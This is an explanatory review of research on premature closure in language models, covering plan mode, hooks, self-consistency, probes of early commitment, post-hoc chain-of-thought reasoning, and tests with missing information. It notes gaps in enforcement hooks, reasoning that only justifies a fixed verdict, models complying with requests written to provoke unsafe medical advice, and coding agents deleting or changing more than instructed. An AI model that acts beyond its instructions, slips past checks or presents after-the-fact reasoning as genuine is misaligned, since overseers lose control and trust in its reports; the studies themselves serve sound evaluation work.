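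When the user already has the missing facts, the model can simply ask:

> Before you recommend anything, ask me up to three questions whose answers could change your recommendation. For each, say which answer would favor which option. Do not ask about anything you can look up in the code.

Having the model ask the user questions first is meant to stop it from answering without information it needs. Requiring it to say which option each answer would favor discourages questions that cannot affect the choice. The model can still ask about the wrong things, for the reasons Reber and colleagues found, and the user may not know the answers. The software around the model may also discourage questions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that "auto mode" in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Auto mode is usually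 the starting mode on several of the company's paid plans.

### Several samples and separate reviewers

In self-consistency, a method Wang and colleagues published in 2023, a model works through the same problem several times, and the most common final answer becomes the verdict. The votes also show how settled the verdict is. A split of seven answers for the database and three for the broker suggests that the choice depends on something the prompt leaves open. Even if all ten agree, they may share the same mistake, because they come from the same model and prompt.

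In multi-agent debate, from Du and colleagues, several copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. Developers can also give copies different jobs, such as proposing an option, attacking it and judging the result. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this division of work in coding, where the roles may include planner, coder, reviewer and tester. These arrangements mainly target the failure to consider alternatives, because a copy that did not write the recommendation has no earlier text to stay consistent with.

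Anthropic recommends this kind of separation for reviewing code. The reviewer starts a fresh conversation and sees the changes and the criteria, but not the reasoning behind the changes. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that fixing them all leads to needless complexity. *PreFlect* (2026), which has a model criticize an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, limits the critic to the two most serious errors. A prompt for the job queue can combine both ideas:

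> You did not write this recommendation. Using only the team's description, list at most two errors that would change the choice. If there are none, say so.

A judge added to the workflow may favor whichever answer comes first, so a careful team shows it the answers in both orders. Reber and colleagues similarly averaged two passes of their matching model because its score could change when two questions swapped places. A judge from the same model family as the others may also miss the same errors they do.

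### Plan mode and written specifications

A coding agent has another way to settle too early, which is to install the broker before looking at how the application creates its jobs. A user can ask it to investigate first:

> Do not edit anything yet. Find every place that creates a background job, and give the file and line for each. Say what you did not check. Then propose a plan.

Plan mode in Claude Code builds this request into the software. The agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. The software blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. The user can edit the plan, send it back with comments, or approve it and choose whether to review each edit.

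Other companies restrict their agents differently during planning. JetBrains' *Plan Mode* limits its agent, Junie, to read-only operations and treats the plan as a document to revise as the requirements change. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* describes a stricter version, in which the agent can't run terminal commands. That prevents accidental changes, but it also stops the agent from using a command to measure how many jobs the shop runs. The mode leaves every connected outside tool available, so the agent may still be able to make changes through one of them.

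*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a change in how OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, plans its work. An early version switched the main agent in and out of a planning state, but the agent sometimes failed to switch back and couldn't edit anything until a person intervened. OpenDev now hands planning to a separate agent that has no tools that can modify the project. That agent explores the code and writes a plan with seven parts: the goal, context, files to modify, new files, steps, ways to verify the result, and risks.

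OpenDev can also have a model think in a separate step with no tools. Bui reasons that a list of available tools pushes a model to act quickly when it should be thinking. This is an explanation of a design choice, not an experimental finding.

A written specification delays the work further. For large features, Anthropic recommends that the model first interview the user about the design, edge cases and tradeoffs, then write a specification for a fresh session to implement. A useful specification lists the files involved and what is out of scope, and ends with a test that shows the feature works. In Anthropic's course *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, engineers take an approved specification into plan mode and let the model question them again. The interview is meant to fill in missing information, while plan mode is meant to keep the model from acting before it checks.

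Both can fail because a plan is itself a verdict. An agent can read two files, settle on the broker and write twelve orderly steps for installing it. Plan mode holds back the edits, but it does not check that the agent read the right code. The user's approval is supposed to catch such mistakes, but a hurried user may approve a tidy plan without reading it. Claude Code also lets users have plans approved automatically, which removes the human check. Anthropic advises skipping the plan when a user could describe the change in one sentence. Developers disagree about whether newer models still need plan mode.

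### Instructions and enforcement

A model may ignore any of the instructions above, even if a team stores them permanently. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and a team could add a rule there such as "Measure the number of jobs before changing how we queue them." Anthropic says that the model treats this file as "context, not enforced configuration" and that compliance is not guaranteed, especially when instructions are vague or conflict. The model is also less likely to follow instructions in a long file, so adding a new rule after every mistake can make the older rules less effective.

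A workflow can enforce the delay so that the model can't choose to skip it. OpenDev's planning agent cannot edit the project because it has no editing tool. Claude Code has hooks, small programs that run automatically at set points, such as just before an edit. According to Anthropic, a hook can block the edit and send the model a reason. The team could write one that blocks changes to the queue code until a file of load measurements exists, with the message "Measure peak load first." ECLoop, a research system that Xu and colleagues built to prevent premature commitment, holds an agent's actions until the agent has evidence.

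Hooks can have gaps. A hook that runs only on the editing tools will miss a file the agent changes through a terminal command. If the hook's program crashes, Claude Code usually lets the edit go ahead unless the team has configured it to block. A team can also set a hook to keep the agent working until its tests pass, but Claude Code overrides the hook after eight consecutive blocks. For firm prohibitions, Anthropic recommends its permission rules over hooks meant to recognize particular commands.

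Checking that evidence exists is also much easier for software than checking that it is relevant. The agent could satisfy the team's hook by measuring the load at three in the morning, or it could measure the peak correctly and still install the broker it had already chosen. A team can have a second model judge whether the evidence supports the edit. The software will still enforce the decision, but the second model may also reach its verdict too early.

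## Experiments that track when a model's answer becomes fixed

Researchers have two main ways to find out when a model settles on an answer. They can interrupt its reasoning and ask for its answer, or they can examine its internal activity while it reasons.

### Interrupting the reasoning

The most common method is forced answer completion. A researcher lets the model reason to the end and answer, then splits its chain of thought into sentences. The researcher then gives the model the question again with none of the reasoning, then with the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on up to all n sentences. Each time, the researcher adds a marker that ends the reasoning and an opening such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records how the model completes it. This produces a sequence of answers A_0, A_1, …, A_n, where A_k is the answer after k sentences of reasoning.

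The last switch is the last place where two neighboring answers differ:

t* = max { i : A_i ≠ A_{i+1} }

If the answer never changes, t* is −1 by convention. Here is an invented sequence for the slow web page, where the real cause is a loop:

| Sentences of reasoning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced answer | index | index | loop | index | index | loop | loop | loop | loop |

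The answer switches three times, and t* is 4 because A_4 is "index" and A_5 is "loop". Sentences 6 to 8 don't change the answer. A brief switch like the "loop" after sentence 2 may be noise, so Datta and colleagues also smooth their sequences, counting a new answer only once it has held for several sentences in a row. If two in a row are enough, this sequence has only one switch, and it is counted one sentence later than it would be without smoothing.

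Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic used the method, which they called "early answering", in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In one of their examples, a model works out 5! by writing 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 and then multiplying. Early answering cuts the text off before the multiplication. A companion test inserts a mistake, such as a product of 100 instead of 120, to see whether the model's answer reflects the mistake. The models of the time relied heavily on their reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. They relied on it most in two tests of logical reasoning, perhaps because they could not do those without it.

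Datta and colleagues saw Qwen3-4B change its answer in 32% of queries overall, but the rate varied widely by task. After smoothing, the answer changed in 76.5% of mathematics problems with numerical answers, 37% of search queries, 33% of multiple-choice questions and about 1% of choices between software tools. The right tool may have been obvious from the request, so the low rate for tool choices is not necessarily a concern for agents.

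Many of the early answers may have been right, and the last switch can be identified only after the reasoning ends. Suppose the assistant settles on the loop after sentence 5, then uses the next three sentences to check the query log, which confirms that answer. This measure treats those three sentences as having no effect, but they would have changed the answer if the log had shown a single query.

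Datta and colleagues also trained a probe to stop the model once its answer looked stable. On Qwen3-4B, this saved 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. The result is useful for reducing costs, but it is little evidence about premature closure, because stopping early also doesn't lower accuracy when the model holds the same wrong answer from the first sentence to the last.

A forced answer may also differ from the one the model would have reached, because an interrupted model has to answer even if it was still weighing several options. For multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable option, so their results don't distinguish a slight preference from certainty.

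### Walk or drive to the car wash

A wrong answer that persists through a long chain of thought is better evidence of premature closure. One well-studied example began as a post on the social network Mastodon. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. The poster tried the question on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and got the answer "walk" from all four.

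For *Committed Before Reasoning*, published in July 2026, the independent researcher Heejin Jo asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a 100-meter version of the question 210 times. The model said to walk 194 times and to drive 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation 6 times. Jo tried five sets of instructions, each with the model's thinking mode on and off, and the model wrongly said to walk in 85–100% of samples in every combination. One set stated that the car was in the user's driveway, but that did not help, so missing information does not explain the failure.

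The apparent benefit of thinking disappeared when Jo raised the limit on replies from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. In the first run, with the lower limit, the wrong answer appeared in only 45–95% of the thinking-mode samples, and Jo nearly reported that thinking helped. Jo then read the 35 replies that contained no recommendation and found that the limit had cut off 31 of them mid-thought.

Some of the instructions made the model fill in a template called STAR (situation, task, action, result). In every sample with a role description and this template, Qwen3-8B's answer was to walk. Jo suggests that the "action" slot fixes the answer early. However, 17 of 20 samples with no instructions already gave that answer, so the template could not have made the results much worse.

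The same template had the opposite effect on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, February 2026) reports that it raised correct answers from 0 to 17 out of 20, while giving the model facts about the user and the car instead produced only 6. The "task" line was about the car (for example, getting it to the car wash) in all 17 correct replies and about the person in the three wrong ones. The template seems to help by making the model write down a goal before it chooses an action, which works only if the goal is right.

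A follow-up in March, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), suggests that it also matters whether the answer comes before or after the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with the template alone. Jo then placed the template inside the long prompt of a real interview-coaching product, which also told the model to "lead with specifics". Correct answers fell to 0 of 20 with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One reply began "Short answer: Walk" and then worked through the template, correctly noting that the car had to be at the car wash.

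That reply is an example of reasoning that comes too late to affect the verdict. But the long prompt differed from the short one in many ways, including telling the model to play a job candidate, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of order. Jo also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so the perfect score may partly reflect a better model.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) offers a different explanation, salience bias. The distance is the only number in the question, so Gemini and DeepSeek models judge whether it is walkable and ignore the purpose of the trip. About 70% of Sonnet 4.5's errors in Jo's February study fit this description. If this explanation is right, the model misreads the question from the start, and more reasoning about whether 100 meters is a short walk will only confirm the answer.

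### Reading an answer before the model writes it

For every token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe on these activations to predict the answer the model will eventually give.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this at the last token before the reasoning begins. They used small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, which are old and had no special training in reasoning, and tasks with two possible answers. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

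w = μ_yes − μ_no

The more closely the activations for a new question point in the direction w, the more likely the model is to answer "yes". The researchers scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes scored at least 0.988 on spotting anachronisms and judging social behavior, 0.81–0.96 on the plausibility of statements about sports, and 0.69–0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6%. It makes sense that an answer is harder to predict if the model has not yet worked it out.

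Cox and colleagues tested whether this direction influences the answer by adding it to the activations while the model wrote. This flipped correct answers more often than adding an unrelated direction at equal strength. Sometimes the model invented facts to fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other times it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow.

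Both patterns look like justification after the fact, but the researchers produced them artificially. The researchers were also still pushing when the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed that answer directly rather than an earlier decision. In one model trained to reason, the probe had some success, but pushing rarely changed the answer.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared three ways of detecting a model's answer during its reasoning: a probe, forced answers, and a separate "reader" model that reported when the written reasoning pointed to an answer. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests factual recall, the probe and forced answers revealed the eventual choice long before the text did. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods improved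 gradually as the reasoning progressed. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The difference between the tests was smaller for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers show the difference. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe predicted the model's choice with over 90% confidence from the start. When asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, the model first favored the answer for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. The reasoning then took the version number into account, and both the text and the probe switched to the Python 3 answer. Stopping the model when the probe reached 90% would have produced a wrong answer.

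Expressions of doubt were at least partly genuine. Moments of reconsidering, backtracking or sudden realization were about twice as common per step in replies where the probe was less confident. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether the doubt appeared before or after the internal change.

Jo also looked for an early answer inside Qwen3-8B, using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle's answer was "walk" for 15 of 22 replies, including 5 of the 6 that went on to recommend driving. On unrelated text, it answered "walk" 17% of the time. This is consistent with a model that leans towards walking and occasionally corrects itself, but the samples are tiny. The oracle's answers also depended on how the question was worded. In 16 replies where the activations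 included the answer "walk", the oracle identified it twice when given an open question and 11 times when given a choice between walking and driving.

A probe has to learn what an early answer looks like. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid this step by calculating how likely the model is to continue with each answer. At each token they compute:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

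The researchers count the model as committed once δ is at least 2 in either direction (about 88% confidence) and the preferred answer stays the same until the verdict appears. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and asked for a short reply with the verdict on the last line. On average, the model committed 17–31 tokens before anyone could read its answer.

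In a reply of about 40 tokens, that may only mean the model had finished the sum and still had a line or two to write. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the written reasoning is unfaithful, but they do show that the model can commit to a wrong answer. On a task that compared two sums, it did so in eight cases, on average 19 tokens before writing the answer.

### Whether the reasoning produces the verdict or justifies it

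An answer that a probe can predict early may still change. Cox and colleagues found that deleting the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, the task where the probes predicted answers almost perfectly.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence in a model's reasoning that settles its answer. They made the model answer after each sentence and found the one that produced the largest jump in its confidence. When gpt-oss-20b solved mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the second largest. Gemma 4 26B often reached that sentence after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

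Reasoning before the boundary affected the final answer. In many cases gpt-oss-20b had high confidence in another answer, sometimes several in turn, before rejecting it. After the boundary, the reasoning often still included doubts and rechecks, but they had little effect on the answer.

To test the two parts, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and discarded the rest of the text, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier part intact, it kept its answer in 95%. When they changed half the numbers, it kept its answer in 27% of runs for the earlier part and 72% for the later part. They conclude that the later text has little or no influence, but changing half the numbers in it still changed more than a quarter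 of the answers.

They also excluded every problem the model could solve without reasoning, so their results cannot show how often a model starts with its answer already fixed. This exclusion may partly explain why they found that the boundary depended mainly on the model, while Boppana and colleagues found a strong effect of difficulty.

The clearest evidence that reasoning produces answers is that accuracy rises as models reason more. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) stopped Qwen3-14B at different points in its reasoning and forced it to answer, using 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. It answered 50.4% correctly with no reasoning, 60.0% when stopped at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192. Accuracy fell by about 18 points when they substituted reasoning from a different question, so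 the content of the reasoning mattered as well as its length. When the reasoning was complete, the forced answers matched the model's own at least 98% of the time. They could not check this match partway through, because the model had not yet given its own answer.

One study mainly tested whether asking a model to reason less makes it reach its answer sooner. Telling Qwen3-14B its token limit shortened its reasoning by 12–17% but did not consistently improve the answer it had at a given point. Asking it to be concise and prioritize an early answer worked better, raising accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. At 2,048 tokens, it was unclear whether this instruction still helped.

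OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a built-in effort setting. Answers from finished low- or medium-effort runs were 14.5–26.3 points more accurate than high-effort answers when the researchers cut the reasoning off at the same length. At 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from lower-effort runs that had already finished. High effort could still be more accurate if it had time to finish. A lower setting is therefore useful under a tight deadline, but it mostly makes the model stop sooner.

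The experiments suggest that written reasoning produces the verdict when the model cannot answer without it, and mostly justifies the verdict when the model could have answered anyway. It is unclear which applies to recommendations, because the experiments mostly used questions with one right answer. A model can name a plausible job queue immediately, as it can recall a fact, but the better choice may depend on a comparison that it has not made.

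### Training a model to commit later

If early commitment harms reasoning, training a model to commit later should improve its answers. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (May 2026) tested this in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*. They first made two 32-billion-parameter models answer at 11 points in their reasoning and had another model check the reasoning for logical flaws. On a test of common sense, reasoning in which the answer was fixed early had 2.8 times as many flaws as reasoning in which confidence grew. The pattern held even among correct answers. On the other three tests, the ratio was only 1.1 to 1.3.

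Their training method, progressive confidence shaping, adds a second signal to ordinary training on right and wrong answers. It forces answers at six evenly spaced points, from the start of the reasoning to the end, and records the share that are correct at each, c_1 to c_6. It then subtracts this penalty from the attempt's training score:

P = η × (0.5c_1 + 0.3c_2 + 0.1c_3 − 0.1c_4 − 0.3c_5 − 0.5c_6)

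η sets the strength of the penalty. Take η = 1 and an attempt whose share of correct answers rises steadily from 0 to 1. P is −0.7, so the attempt earns a bonus of 0.7. An attempt that is right from beginning to end has a P of 0 and earns no bonus. The method therefore prefers a model that works out the answer to one that knew it all along, even though an early correct answer is not a failure.

The largest gain came on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target. On a hard version, Qwen2.5-3B solved 61.1% of puzzles in a single attempt, compared with 19.1% after ordinary training, a gain of 42 points. Discouraging early commitment accounts for only part of this gain, because the method also rewards failed attempts that come across the right answer along the way. When the researchers applied the method only to successful attempts, the gain was 24 points.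 On an easier version of the puzzle, the full method added only 2.2 points.

Gains elsewhere were smaller. Three Qwen3 models improved by 2.9–5.8 points on science questions. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 13 of 30 problems (43.3%) at least once in 64 attempts, up from 11 (36.7%).

An earlier method, *PACR* (2025), also rewards reasoning steps that raise a model's confidence in the correct answer, but it does not penalize steps that fail to raise it. Both methods require the correct answer during training, so they are hard to apply to open-ended recommendations.

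Gai and colleagues also found evidence that training rewards cause early verdicts. Under ordinary training on Countdown, some versions of the model stopped writing out their reasoning. When the researchers told one of these versions to explain its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 puzzles, and its reasoning contained 169 flaws. A version that had kept writing out its full reasoning solved 98, and its reasoning contained two flaws.

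Rewards for correct answers are probably not the only cause. Among Qwen3 models that had not yet been trained with such rewards, the larger ones' answers to chemistry questions became fixed earlier. Gai and colleagues see this as a sign that premature confidence increases with model size, but the larger models may simply have learned more chemistry.

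## Experiments that withhold information the model needs

The models in those experiments had all the facts they needed, so more thinking could in principle have led them to the right answer. Other researchers withhold something, such as the correct option, part of the request or the name of the file to delete. The model should then ask for what is missing or abstain (decline to answer or act).

### Medical questions with something missing

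Handler and colleagues tested five models between November 2025 and April 2026. They used 500 questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They deleted the correct option from half of the questions in each set and mixed these with the intact ones. They told the models to choose the best option, or to abstain if none was appropriate.

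When the correct option was missing, the models still chose an answer 55–81% of the time on MedQA and 53–82% on AfriMed-QA. The researchers then added a safety prompt telling the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct, and the average rate of answering fell from about 70% to 48% on both sets. Grok 3 improved the most, but it also lost accuracy on the intact questions, which suggests that it improved partly by becoming more reluctant to answer anything. The other four models lost only one percentage point of accuracy on those questions on average.

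This test is narrower than it sounds, because it removed only the matching option and left the description of the patient complete. It also supplied four diagnoses to choose from, which doctors don't get. A model that has learned that exam questions always have an answer might pick the closest option, and the instruction to choose the "best" one encourages that.

The open-ended questions are closer to what patients ask a chatbot. The researchers used 861 conversations from HealthBench, a test with scoring criteria written by physicians. In 181 of them, the patient left out important details but nothing suggested danger. One patient, for example, described recurring hand tremors with almost no context. The models answered these without asking for more information 73–96% of the time. In another 180, details were missing but the problem might have been urgent, and the rate of premature closure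 was only 5–36%.

Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but overlook missing information when a case looks harmless. However, they defined premature closure as answering without asking a question in the harmless-looking cases, but as giving advice without directing the patient to appropriate care in the urgent ones. A model could therefore do perfectly on the urgent cases by sending every patient with chest pain to hospital without asking anything. The low rate of premature closure in those cases shows that models recognize emergencies, but not that they notice missing information.

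For open questions, the safety prompt told the models to recommend immediate care in a possible emergency and to express uncertainty when they lacked information. It reduced premature closure by 4–8 points on HealthBench. It did not make the models more hesitant when the patient had given enough detail. They asked for clarification or referred the patient elsewhere in 3.5% of those cases with either prompt.

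The last test used 191 requests that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. One was for notes to discharge a five-year-old with antibiotics, though the child had clear signs of appendicitis. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts.

This table gives the percentage of premature closure without and then with the safety prompt:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
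| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA, correct option removed | 81 → 65 | 78 → 53 | 55 → 48 | 64 → 42 | 75 → 29 |
| AfriMed-QA, correct option removed | 82 → 66 | 74 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 68 → 47 | 73 → 34 |
| HealthBench | 25 → 19 | 45 → 38 | 34 → 28 | 21 → 16 | 24 → 16 |
| Requests written to provoke errors | 59 → 51 | 91 → 82 | 77 → 62 | 74 → 54 | 90 → 76 |

The models' ranking changes with the task. Without the safety prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst when the correct option was missing but the best on the provocative requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best on the multiple-choice questions but the second worst on HealthBench. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that is cautious on one of these tests will be cautious elsewhere.

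The multiple-choice results are simple counts, but the last two rows depend on a model's judgment. GPT-5.4 was the main judge and Claude Opus 4.7 the second, so each judged its own answers. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate on HealthBench according to its own verdicts. The two judges agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.685, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they could make the same mistakes.

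### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often leave details out of a request at first and add them as they talk. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) studies this by cutting complete tasks into pieces. One task is to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add his speed, the target and the melting. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out.

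The researchers gave 15 models 600 tasks of six kinds, including writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. When they split each task across several messages, average scores were 39% lower than when the models received the whole task at once. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so the rewording does not explain the drop. Scores fell as much for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, as for the others. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task into just two pieces was enough to lower scores.

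The models could still do the tasks. Their scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled.

Laban and colleagues blame this partly on models answering too soon. For the coding and arithmetic tasks, they grouped conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer:

| Point in the conversation of the first full answer | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
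| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average final score | 30.9 | 40.5 | 51.7 | 60.4 | 64.4 |

The scores double from left to right, but this is only a correlation. Nobody made the models wait, and they may have waited more often on tasks they were going to solve anyway. The scores in the last column may also be too high. A conversation ends as soon as an answer is correct, so if the researchers measured timing relative to the number of turns that took place, every correct first answer would count as a late one. That would not explain the rise across the other columns. Three of the 15 models scored lower in the last column than in the one before it.

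A different test gives better evidence that the earlier conversation lowers scores. At the end of each split conversation, the simulated user repeated all the pieces in a single message. GPT-4o then averaged 76.6, up from 59.1 without the reminder. When it received the same pieces as a list at the start of a new conversation, it averaged 90.9. The final message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so something in the earlier turns must have lowered its score. The model's own guesses are a likely cause. Across all the models, even correct programs were 27% longer when the request had arrived in pieces, which suggests that parts of earlier attempts had stayed in the code.

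Laban and colleagues advise users to ask a confused model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation.

### Whether a tentative answer is a mistake

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object that an early, tentative answer is not simply an error. Developers train models to be helpful, and users usually prefer a provisional answer to a series of questions. If an assistant suggests an index for the slow page and the programmer replies that the table already has one, the exchange has wasted a few seconds but produced a useful fact. The simulated users in the earlier study never corrected the model's wrong assumptions. They moved on to the next piece of the request, and the model could treat their silence as approval.

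Their remedy adds a "mediator" rather than changing the model's behavior. The mediator is a model that rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request, which another model then answers. It follows short guidelines that a third model writes by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same tasks. Five examples of each kind of task were enough.

On four of the original six kinds of task, GPT-5.2 scored above 90% when requests were complete, 48.5% when they arrived in pieces, and 72.6% when the mediator was added. The mediator raised the scores of GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode by 20 and 21 points. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem, since a memory tool that retrieved facts from earlier turns raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only three points.

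Liu and colleagues' mediator received no new facts about the task it was rewriting, yet it recovered more than half of the lost performance, so much of what the model needed must already have been in the conversation. This casts doubt on their argument that a more capable model would not help because part of what the user means is missing from it. One of their published guidelines is that the mediator should use only details from the user and ignore the AI's responses. This discards the early guesses, which is what one would try if Laban and colleagues were right about the cause. The two groups disagree mainly about whether to blame the model for guessing or for failing to abandon a guess.

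Dropping everything the model has inferred is wasteful if most of it was right. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, try to find the specific misreading. Suppose a traveler asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m." Every flight it proposes will then be wrong, however well it understood the rest. When the user rejects a proposal, their method, Loci, considers which answers the user might have in mind and adds up the probability of those that each recorded interpretation rules out:

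c_i = Σ_x b(x) × [1 − ℓ_i(x)]

Here b(x) is the probability that x is what the user wants, and ℓ_i(x) is 1 if interpretation i allows x and 0 otherwise. Loci drops interpretations with high scores, keeps those with low scores and asks the user about those in between.

In guessing games played by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, recovering from a first wrong guess took an average of 8.1 more turns with Loci. It took 12.0 when the model asked the user about each suspected misreading in turn, and 41.8 when it started over. The model was worse than Loci at finding its own misreadings, and recovery took considerably longer when it chose which ones to suspect. Loci needs a list of every possible answer, which exists for a guessing game or a flight search but not for most software requests.

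### Coding requests with more than one meaning

Comparing repeated replies, as with the ten conversations about the job queue, can reveal that a request is ambiguous only if the replies differ. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested whether they differ when the request is for code. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B write ten programs for each request, then ran all ten on the same inputs. If the outputs always matched, they counted the programs as following one reading of the request.

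They mainly used 378 short Python tasks, in versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. All ten programs behaved identically in 50–73% of these tasks, depending on the model and the version. In 23–55% of the tasks, all ten behaved identically and were wrong, compared with 10–16% for the original wording.

A reply can fail the tests without misreading the request. One of the original tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest whole number. The model's reading was at least as natural as the tests' reading, and no reading can satisfy all of a contradictory request. The study is therefore weak evidence that models misread requests, but much stronger evidence that a request can be unclear even when a model's replies to it match.

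Arithmetic supports the same conclusion. If a share ε of a model's programs would follow a second reading, the chance that k samples all miss it is (1 − ε)^k. With ten samples and ε = 0.26, that chance is 5%. Ten matching programs therefore cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a reading that the model would follow a quarter of the time. Ruling out one that it would follow 1% of the time takes about 300 samples. Even then, the user may have meant something that the model would never produce.

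This limits methods that use disagreement to decide when to ask. Richter and Papadakis had GPT-4.1-mini question a simulated user only when its programs disagreed. On the ambiguous tasks, its success rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still below the roughly 76% it had solved with the original wording. Across the five sets of underspecified tasks, it delivered a wrong program without asking in 11–50% of cases. When it did ask, it sometimes asked about the wrong thing. For example, if two programs share a basic misreading and differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model asks about empty lists.

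### Agents that act on incomplete instructions

A misreading is more serious when it leads an agent to delete something. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test, UnderSpecBench, from 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a codebase or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents worked in isolated environments and could act without permission. A program checked whether they had changed the wrong thing or more than they should have.

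When agents acted, they overstepped in at least one of these ways 56–68% of the time. The paper's abstract gives this as a share of all runs, but agents often took no action, so the true share was 27–46%. Each task also has only one approved outcome, so the test may count a few defensible actions as violations.

How clearly the instruction identified the target made the biggest difference. When the instruction named the target exactly, 68% of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct. When it used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one", only 9% were. Vague wording about the action did less harm, because an agent that knows the target can often work out what to do.

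The possible damage had almost no effect on how often agents acted, although the value of information implies that a larger possible loss should make asking a question more worthwhile. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared or live system.

How often an agent asked a question depended on both the model and the scaffold. DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38–45%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but only 11% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing a tool for it, but they did not test this.

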